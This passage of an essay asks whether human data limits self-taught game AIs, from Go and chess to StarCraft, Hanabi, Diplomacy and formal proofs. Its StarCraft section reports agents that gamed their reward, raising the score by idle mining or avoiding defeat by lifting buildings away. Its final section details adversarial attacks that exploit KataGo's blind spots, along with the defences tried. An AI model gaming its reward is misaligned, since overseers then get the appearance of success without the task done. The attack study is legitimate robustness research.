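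- **Crawling along the second line.** Each stone there secures about one point of territory, while the opponent again gets a wall. Hence the proverb that the second line is the route to defeat. Players now credit AlphaGo with a joseki called the giant crawl, which consists of doing this repeatedly.

All three are legal, so a player who tries them is still playing Go. They are weaker evidence about learning without human data, because AlphaGo first learned from human games. The 3-3 invasion is the exception, because AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also came to favour it. However, the published timeline does not show how early in a game AlphaGo Zero invaded.

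### Chess: familiar values, unfamiliar trades

Chess players learn early that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The rules define only how the pieces move and what counts as checkmate, so a program that starts from the rules alone could have ended up with a completely different scale.

Self-play did not overturn the textbook values of the chess pieces. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study that looked for human concepts inside the program's network, also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by giving each type of piece a weight. The best-fitting weights were meaningless early in training but settled close to the textbook values. Counting pieces explained much of the evaluation at first, and subtler considerations such as king safety became important later, which is also the order in which human beginners tend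 to learn.

This agreement has a limit, because researchers can only test for concepts they have already defined. A network may also contain many others, as Schut and colleagues found when they looked for ideas missing from human games.

AlphaZero also discovered the chess openings that people favor. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists the 12 that people play most often online, and AlphaZero used each of them frequently at some point in training. The 2022 study found that nearly all of the oldest recorded human games begin with the pawn in front of the king, and that other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead began by trying every first move about equally and then narrowed its choice.

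AlphaZero's style differed from human habits mainly in how much it would give up for an active position. In one game it gave up four pawns for a lasting advantage, with no immediate attack to justify them, which was much more than most players would have considered. Silver told MIT Technology Review that its way of understanding the position was "unthinkable according to the norms of chess". That seems too strong, because players have offered pawns for quicker development for centuries, in openings called gambits.

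AlphaZero also became known for pushing the pawn in front of a rook far up the edge of the board, where it cramped the enemy king. Teachers tell beginners not to waste time on edge pawns in the opening, but strong attacking players had occasionally made such advances before, so here too the program did more often what people already did.

### Why only rules of skill fell

| Game | Human belief | What the program did | What the rules allow |
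|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Use an opening 1 to slot the 5 point | Split the back checkers | Moving to any point that the opponent does not block |
| Go | Finish a joseki before playing elsewhere | Left it early | Playing on almost any empty point |
| Go | Do not invade at 3-3 early on | Invaded early | The same |
| Go | Do not crawl along the second line | Crawled repeatedly | The same |
| Chess | Do not give up several pawns without a quick return | Gave up four for a better position | Losing any number of pawns; only checkmate wins |
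| Chess | Leave the edge pawns alone in the opening | Advanced one towards the enemy king | Advancing a pawn when the square ahead is free |

Every belief in the table is a rule of skill, but this is not strong support for the view that self-play only explores a fixed space, because the result could not have been different. A rule of skill includes a claim that games can refute, for instance that slotting wins more often than splitting. A constitutive rule includes no such claim, so nobody could show by winning at chess that knights ought to move differently. Every training game also followed the existing rules, so self-play produced no evidence about what would happen under others.

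Human innovators have also challenged rules of skill, as Go Seigen did when he criticised a popular eighth move. The pattern in the table also does not affect Halina's view, because her claim was about how players think.

Blocking points, territory, influence and the value of the pieces all reappeared in programs that had never seen a human game. Within the layer of skill, the programs differed from people mostly in how they weighed these concepts against each other, for example how many pawns a good position is worth or how much territory makes up for an opponent's wall. An expert who changes those weights may have to rethink hundreds of positions, but can do so with the same vocabulary. This fits Beheim's finding that the main families of Go openings survived.

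Searle would probably object to calling the programs players. He thinks that constitutive rules exist only because people accept them and can represent them in language, which is why he can teach his dog to come when called but not to play chess. By that standard AlphaGo Zero does not follow the rules of Go, although it has no way of breaking them. The classification still holds, because the beliefs in the table belonged to people, and the people who tested them in tournaments were playing.

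### Moves that nobody considers

Some beliefs are so deep that they determine which moves a player notices. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an opposing checker and two to build a blocking point on his 7 point. Three world-class commentators approved. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* says it is "hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else".

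TD-Gammon recommended the same hit, followed by moving two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional standards this was wrong because it gave up a better defensive position and left the blocking checkers on a worse point. In the program's rollouts it was better by nearly a tenth of a point per game, a substantial margin at that level. Most experts accepted the result and concluded that they had underrated the 17 point in general. Woolsey's warning applies here too, since the rollouts were TD-Gammon's own.

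The rules allowed Sylvester to make the program's play, but in practice a belief like the old one can be as hard to change as a rule. If no strong player ever makes a move, nobody collects the results that would show it to be good. A false belief can then last for decades, even though any player is free to test it.

These beliefs are also hard to find. Schauer (2018), writing about law, argues that people prohibit only what somebody might plausibly do. Signs on the Massachusetts Turnpike once told drivers not to reverse to an exit they had missed, which suggests that some drivers did. By the same reasoning, Go players have a proverb about the second line because crawling there is tempting. People don't make proverbs against plays that never occur to them, so a list of broken proverbs will miss some of the deepest assumptions that self-play exposed.

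An assumption like this belongs to Boden's "conceptual space" under the community reading, perhaps more securely than any proverb, because it limits what players can think of. It does not belong under the rules reading. The distinction between rules and skill shows that the assumption is not part of the game, but it can't show which reading to prefer.

### When programmers turn advice into a limit

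A belief about good play can become a hard limit when someone writes it into a program. Earlier Go programs, for example, were barred from filling in their own eyes, a ban that AlphaGo Zero's designers left out. The rules of Go permit such moves, but self-play could never have revealed a position where one was good, because the programs would never have tried it.

Leaving out the ban let the program play legal games of Go that it otherwise could not have played. But the ban was written into the code, not learned from human games, so a program could learn entirely by self-play with the ban in place, or start from human games without it. Human data makes some moves improbable, and further training can reverse that, but training cannot restore moves that the code excludes.

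### Good shape

Go players say that stones have good shape when they work together efficiently. Teachers correct bad shape in their pupils' games, often before working out whether it does any harm in that position. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a social rule exists when people treat it as a standard for justifying their own conduct and criticising other people's. *Constitutive Rules and the Internal Point of View* (Roversi, 2018) connects this idea with Searle's. By Hart's test, good shape may well be a rule among Go players.

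The rule that players should make good shape is regulative in Searle's terms, like driving on the right, rather than constitutive, because Go would exist without it. It is also a rule of skill. Players make good shape because it helps them win, so a fixed idea of good shape should give way if it conflicts with the score. Much of the rule must be sound, since AlphaGo Zero arrived at shape without any teacher.

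Self-play could overturn human conventions in Go, such as those about good shape, because the score does not depend on them. In some sports the equivalent of shape decides the result. Suits came to think that diving and gymnastics are not games in his sense, because judges compare each performance with an ideal. He classed the demand for a clean landing from the parallel bars as a rule of skill, but no gymnast could refute it by stumbling and winning, because judges deduct marks for a stumble. If Go had judges who awarded points for elegant shape, a self-taught program would have learned to satisfy them and would not have overturned the convention.

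### A rule that rests on a belief

The points that White receives for moving second are part of Go's scoring rules, so they are constitutive, but their number depends on a belief about how much the first move is worth. Go associations have raised the number more than once, after Black kept winning too many games. Self-play could refute the belief by showing that the current number is too high or too low, but the rule would stay in force until an association changed it.

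## Does human data limit a learner or help it?

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because Go suits self-play unusually well. A player has at most 361 places to put a stone, and every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. The first games therefore contain some evidence about which moves help a player win. Domains without these advantages are a harder test of the argument that human data limits how good a system can become.

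### StarCraft with and without human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They play in real time, with most of the map hidden. For each action, a player picks a type of order, the units to carry it out and a target, so there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. A game can last thousands of steps.

DeepMind first tried to train agents to play *StarCraft II* without human data. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained them against the easiest built-in opponent and rewarded them only for the game's result. None developed a workable strategy. The most successful agent avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's range. When the researchers used the game's running score as the reward instead, the agents ended up just leaving their workers to mine, which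 kept the score rising.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's next attempt, started from human play. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe training it on 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players. This training alone produced a policy better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of further training against a large group of other agents, it outranked 99.8% of players.

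AlphaStar used the human games in three ways:

- **A starting point.** Reinforcement learning began with the weights of the policy that imitated people.
- **A penalty for drifting away.** Throughout training, AlphaStar lost some reward if its probabilities moved far from those of the imitation policy.
- **Plans to follow.** In most training games, it received a summary of what one human player had built, including the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for doing something similar. This kept rarer strategies in use.

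The researchers measured the effect of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map, one of the game's three species and much less training. With all three uses of human data, the agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540. The rating fell as the researchers removed these uses, to 149 with no human data. With a gap that large, the weaker agent would win about one game in 3,000.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, because the researchers changed only the use of human data. It is evidence against the strong claim that the same learner would do better without such data. But the runs were short, so they could have missed harm that appears only later, as Sutton's history suggests it might. AlphaStar was also penalized throughout training for drifting from human play, and it never clearly surpassed the best professionals. The experiment doesn't show whether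 dropping the penalty late in training would have made it stronger.

### Why random play can fail

Suppose a learner receives a reward only after choosing the right action k times in a row, and that it picks each action at random from n options. Its chance of success is

(1/n)ᵏ.

If a task takes ten steps and only one of ten options is right at each step, a policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. A policy that has learned from people and gives each right action a probability of 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. It still plays poorly but succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

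If the reward is always 0, basic reinforcement learning never changes the policy. If it is always −1, training lowers the probability of whatever the learner tried, without indicating what to try instead. Self-play avoids both problems in Go because one of the two random players always wins. In StarCraft, two players who give random orders will rarely produce a winner, because winning requires destroying the opponent's base.

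The same problem appears in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. After reinforcement learning, the policy could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. A policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward with the same reinforcement learning.

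Better methods can reduce this dependence on people. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that the program Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to practise. Its version of the game was easier, with fewer possible actions and blocks that broke faster, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, the fact that one learner failed without human data does not prove that every learner needs it.

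People can also help a learner without giving it examples. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a five-against-five video game, entirely by self-play from random weights, and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 after ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system chose from at least 8,000 actions at each step and that a game took about 20,000 steps. Its designers used what people knew about how to win to add small rewards for collecting gold, killing opponents, destroying towers and the like, so the system did not have to wait until the end of a game to learn anything.

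### A signal that self-play cannot choose

More computation or a better method may overcome the practical problem of difficult exploration, but cooperation can create a problem that no amount of self-play will solve.

Suppose two players who cannot talk to each other must each show a red or a blue flag. They both score 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't.

| | Partner shows red | Partner shows blue |
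|---|---|---|
| **Player shows red** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player shows blue** | 0 | 1 |

A self-taught policy shows red with probability p. When it plays a copy of itself, the average score is

p² + (1 − p)².

The slope of this function is 4p − 2, so training raises p when p is above ½ and lowers it when p is below ½. A run that starts at 0.51 ends with a policy that always shows red, while one that starts at 0.49 ends with a policy that always shows blue, and both policies get a perfect score in self-play.

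Now suppose that people always show red. Policies that learned blue score 0 with them. Longer training does not help, because swapping the names of the colours leaves the table unchanged, so for every training run that leads to red, there is an equally likely one that leads to blue. Nothing in the rules or the reward indicates which colour people use, but a single recorded human game would.

Go doesn't have this problem, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy secures the best result the position allows against any opponent, whatever their habits. AlphaGo Zero does not play perfectly, but it could learn to beat people without knowing how they play.

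The red flag is also a different kind of convention from a Go proverb, which can turn out to be wrong when tested in games. Showing red works only because other people do it, so a program that shows blue has not proved the convention wrong.

### Hanabi and the problem of private codes

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has many such signals. Players try to build five piles, one in each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. A player can give a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in someone else's hand. The supply of hints is limited, so experienced players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, they may treat a hint about a card as a suggestion to play it.

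Programs that learn by self-play develop codes too, but these can be arbitrary. A hint about red might come to mean "discard your oldest card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-taught programs averaged about 24 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 when paired with programs from separate training runs of the same method.

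Their remedy, other-play, trains a policy π to do well with a partner that has the same policy but different labels:

maximise the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ.

J is the average score of the pair, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. A code in which red means "discard" fails if the partner's red is the player's green, so training favours conventions that do not depend on particular colours.

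With other-play, programs from separate runs averaged about 15 points when they played together. The average rose to about 22 when the researchers also trained each program to predict which of its own cards were playable. In a small test with 20 people, a program trained with other-play averaged 15.8 points, compared with 9.2 for an ordinary self-play program. Neither program had learned from human games, so better training can remove part of the difficulty without human data.

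Other-play works when the game contains something that stands out. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers. Nine of them earn 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth earns 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Other-play chooses the tenth, because two strangers can both identify it. The red and blue flags have no such difference, so with a partner whose colours may or may not be swapped, a policy averages ½ for any value of p.

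A program can also learn its partner's conventions through repeated play. If the flag game lasts ten rounds, it can start with either colour and then copy its partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a similar idea in a cooking game. They trained a program with varied self-taught partners, including earlier and less skilful versions, so that it had to adjust to different habits. With human partners, it scored higher than a program trained with imitations of people. A program may therefore not need human records if it can learn its partner's conventions during the game, but it still has to get that information from the partner.

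### Diplomacy: two communities of players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. They all reveal their moves at the same time, and a player usually needs help from others to advance. In the simpler version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play this version of Diplomacy without human data. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so DORA also learned to propose promising combinations for its search to consider. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it did badly among agents that had started from human games, and those agents did badly among copies of DORA. The researchers concluded that self-play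 in Diplomacy can lead to more than one stable way of playing, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman results.

The researchers used the same general approach in the two-player and seven-player versions. DORA's success with two players showed that it could explore an enormous number of actions without human help. Its difficulty with seven came at least partly from the other players' expectations.

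A later agent, Diplodocus, used human games to learn these expectations. Bakhtin and colleagues described it in 2022 in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. For each action a, it combined an estimate of the action's value, u(a), with the probability τ(a) that a person would choose it:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

The constant λ determines how closely the agent follows people. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. If both are equally good, the agent keeps the same percentages. If B is worth 1 point more and λ is 0.25, the agent chooses B about 86% of the time. The human games therefore determine how the agent chooses between equally good actions, but a large enough difference in value can outweigh them.

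In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the Elo ranking. DORA also took part and did much worse. Diplodocus also learned by self-play, so the result favours combining imitation with self-play over imitation alone.

Human data matters even more when Diplomacy players can negotiate. Meta's agent Cicero learned to write messages from about 40,000 human games with dialogue. Across 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. English is useful for negotiation because other people already use it. They wouldn't understand a language that an agent invented through self-play, even if it were better.

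### Copying weak players and beating them

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on transcripts of chess games by players rated up to 1,000. The models never played for a reward and did not look ahead, but with the best settings they played at a rating of about 1,500.

The researchers got this result by lowering the temperature, τ, a number that controls how much a model favours its most likely choice. (It has nothing to do with the τ(a) in the formula for Diplodocus.) If the model gives move a a probability of p(a), it plays the move with a probability proportional to

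p(a)^(1/τ).

Suppose the probabilities of three moves are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, they stay the same, but at 0.1 the first rises to about 0.994. If weak players usually find the right move but make different mistakes, then at a low temperature the model can play the move most of them would choose and leave out the mistakes, much like taking a vote among the players.

The effect disappeared in a model trained on players rated up to 1,500, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most players share. The original AlphaGo's imitation policy gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a low temperature would have made it even less likely. A model that imitates players can therefore play better than the average player by removing individual errors, but it tends to strengthen biases that most of them share.

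### AlphaProof

Reinforcement learning can correct shared errors if the reward does not depend on the people who made them. AlphaProof had such a reward because a computer checked its proofs in the formal language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of search and learning. The network proposed the next step of a proof and estimated how much work remained.

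AlphaProof used human work at several stages. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. For practice problems, DeepMind used another language model to translate roughly a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but they can still be useful practice because the program can try to prove or disprove any statement it receives.

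A program with random weights would have great difficulty starting from Lean alone, because almost any random string of symbols is an invalid proof step and the checker gives no partial credit. StarCraft poses the same exploration problem. The human proofs got AlphaProof to a point where some of its attempts succeeded, and the checker could then reward methods found in no human proof.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning from experience during the competition. It generated many variations of each problem, which people had written, and trained on them for days before it found a proof.

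### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test than any olympiad problem, because no human proof existed to copy. It concerns how often prime numbers occur. A standard formula, Li(x), estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for some constant C and all sufficiently large x, the error satisfies

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x.

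Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after the problem had been open for more than 160 years. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof and that it depends directly only on Mathlib. The proof's formal foundation, like AlphaProof's, is therefore a library that people built.

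The ideas also built on earlier human work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge says that he guided the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument derives from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, which measures how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate for whole numbers because it corresponds to something like differentiating them.

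Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, an existing tool in number theory, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge singled out this length as a detail that would astonish other mathematicians. Claude used human tools, but it had no earlier proof of the hypothesis to copy the length from.

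Some of the input came from other AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6. The same batch of results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it allows a larger error, of about x^θ for some fixed θ below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains that the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new ones. It relied in part on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn.

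Boden would probably have classed much of this as combinational creativity, which human records make easier. A model trained on texts about theta lifts and Stepanov's argument can try to connect them without having to invent both first. Anthropic described an earlier result from a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that Claude can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

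Alpöge's account covers the mathematics but not how Anthropic trained the model. The closest guide is the company's description of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights but may differ from the model Alpöge used. Anthropic trained them on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. If it trained Alpöge's model similarly, a system that first learned from a huge amount of human writing later proved something no person had been able to prove. Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what such a model has learned from text.

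Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first point, at least for the early stages. But expert guidance during a project is different from human data in training, so Claude's need for guidance doesn't show that its training data held it back.

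The proof is strong evidence against a strict ceiling on systems that start with human data. It is weaker evidence against the strong claim, because nobody has trained an equally capable model without human mathematics for comparison. Such a model might find a shorter or stranger proof, but it would still start from a hypothesis and definitions that people chose.

### How closely a learner should follow people

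The formula for Diplodocus also shows how human data could become a real ceiling. Suppose that people choose action B only once in 10,000 times and action A the rest of the time. B leads to a certain win, worth 1, and A to a certain loss, worth −1. With λ at 0.25, the agent would choose B only about 23% of the time, because

0.0001 × exp(2/0.25) ≈ 0.30,

compared with 0.9999 for A. More experience would not change this. The agent already knows the correct values, but the formula continues to hold it close to human habits.

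Human data used only as a starting point does not have this effect, because the reward can later raise the probability of B if the learner tries it often enough. In a game like Go, where the result does not depend on anyone's expectations, designers can therefore start with human games and gradually remove the pull towards human play. If random play already produces useful rewards, they may do even better without human games, since a policy that starts with human habits may rarely try B.

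In StarCraft and formal mathematics, human data helped mainly by bringing the learner close enough to success to receive a useful reward. Dreamer and OpenAI Five suggest that better methods or extra rewards can sometimes do this without human data. How long a learner should keep following human choices depends on whether those choices reflect something about the task or only a habit that the reward can correct.

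In Hanabi with strangers, or Diplomacy with negotiation, people's conventions are part of the task. Two programs that learn only by playing each other can invent a code that is new and surprising, but it is useless to a partner who can't read it. If people have a convention, such as always showing a red flag, a program has to learn it from them, either from records or by playing with them.

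## The blind spots of players trained on their own games

Self-taught Go programs make some mistakes that go unnoticed because they rarely matter when a program plays copies of itself. In 2022 researchers looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They found one so serious that an opponent too weak to beat human amateurs could use it to win nearly every game against KataGo.

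### What a program practises on

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo learn mainly from positions that their own recent versions reach. Training reduces the network's average error over those positions, so each type of position counts in proportion to how often it comes up:

average error = Σ d(s) · e(s)

Here d(s) is the share of training positions of type s, and e(s) is the network's error on them. Suppose a program misjudges a certain shape that turns up in one self-play game in 100,000, and the mistake loses every one of those games. Correcting it would raise the program's win rate against its copies by only 0.001 percentage points, but an opponent who can steer every game towards that shape will always win.

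The mistake may not even lose those few games, because the other player has the same network. If the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, neither side attacks it and the group survives. The result then seems to confirm that the group was safe.

Some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but ordinary self-play has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its last version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning at every step without getting any better. Earlier research gave some reason to expect less of this in Go, as it had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger. KataGo's training site still rates each network against a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because every opponent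 is also a KataGo network.

### An attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. KataGo did not learn during the attack.

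The adversary started from random weights and trained much as AlphaGo Zero had, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

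The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. To block this trick, the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, and they trained another adversary against the modified program.

The new adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

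The second adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 simulations KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, while the adversary used only 600 simulations. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

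A player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could win against it, beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players average 0. At 4,096 simulations, the adversary won 97.3% of games and lost 2.7%, for an average of 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability was at least that high, out of a maximum of 1. But human amateurs beat the adversary, so it was not a strong player in general.

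Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's method by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the same method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt, so other programs share the weakness.

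None of this proves that human games would have prevented the problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had studied with it, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Large rings are probably rare in human games too.

### Why rings are difficult

KataGo's creator gives part of the explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones usually needs two eyes, or enclosed empty points, to be safe from capture. As a shortcut for telling whether an eye is real, players check the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false and will not last. The shortcut can fail when the group forms a ring, because stones that look cut off from each other at the eye may be connected around the rest of the ring.

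Wu says that one such shape, the two-headed dragon, confuses people too at first, but that they usually grasp it quickly once someone explains it. Networks seem to need many more examples, which self-play rarely provides. Wu thinks KataGo therefore handles rings using patterns that work for ordinary groups but are sometimes wrong for rings.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made ring positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

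*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. Against a KataGo network from May 2024, a new adversary used a larger ring and still won 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

Their second defence was an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

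The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that it learned to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can relate distant points directly. It learned only from self-play and reached the level of top human players with enough search. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games by capturing rings.

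Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause of the blind spots, since playing an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration. That is plausible, but all the programs they trained used both self-play and deep neural networks, so the experiments can't show which is responsible. A better test would be to train the same network against varied opponents and then attack it just as hard.

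AlphaStar's large group of training opponents is one model for this. But in the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing. It searches for a variety of situations that an agent handles badly, without first training an adversary.

### Has the weakness gone?

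Wu told the podcast All Things Go, in a conversation Go Magic adapted, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many combinations to cover. The ring can be large or small, its eyes can differ in size, and several other groups may be racing to capture each other at the same time. KataGo can still misjudge a rare combination.

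In August 2026 KataGo began to use transformer networks for its main self-play run, after they proved stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. They may still have the weakness, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had it too. The new networks may do better, since they are stronger and KataGo's training has included ring positions for years, but a fair test would need a new adversary trained against them.

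A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, but this is weak evidence about blind spots. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was mostly a steady contest over territory, so Shin does not seem to have won it by capturing a ring of stones.

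### When the rules change

Changing the rules is another way to take a program beyond the games it has practised. Halina argues that the original AlphaGo could not successfully play even mild variants of Go, such as Tibetan Go, because it was trained only on the standard game. AlphaZero can learn several games, but it starts from scratch for each one, including the new forms of chess on which DeepMind later trained it.

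Halina points out that what AlphaZero learned about shogi would not help it play Go, because the boards and rules are too different. This is a good reason to start from scratch for a new game, but a poor one for a mild variant, where most of the old knowledge still applies.

Silver told MIT Technology Review that people do not need another 2,000 years to adapt to new rules. AlphaZero, however, needed no more than a day to master each of its games. The amount of practice is more telling than the time. A strong player can often adjust to a new rule within a few games by keeping whatever still works, while a program that starts from scratch may need millions of games.

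KataGo shows that part of this limit came from DeepMind's choices and not from self-play. A single KataGo network learned to play on many board sizes and under several sets of rules. Wu also had it analyse the 7 by 7 board, where people had been looking for perfect play since at least the 1990s. It confirmed many of their conclusions, but also found a surprising move that seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules.

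KataGo had more trouble on the 9 by 9 board, where it kept changing its assessment of openings and finding flaws in its own play, so Wu trained a special network for that size. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes several months of extra training on games that started from many different positions. The new network was much stronger on the small board but worse on the full-sized one, where it seemed to have forgotten some important joseki. According to KataGo's release notes, it also has "different blind spots and quirks". The KataGo project also recommends specially trained networks for boards larger than 19 by 19.

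Training under a rule doesn't guarantee that a program will take it into account, either. One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, at 512 simulations, with what they call a gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves that superko forbade.

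Superko rarely decides a game, so a network that mostly ignores it loses little in training. This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

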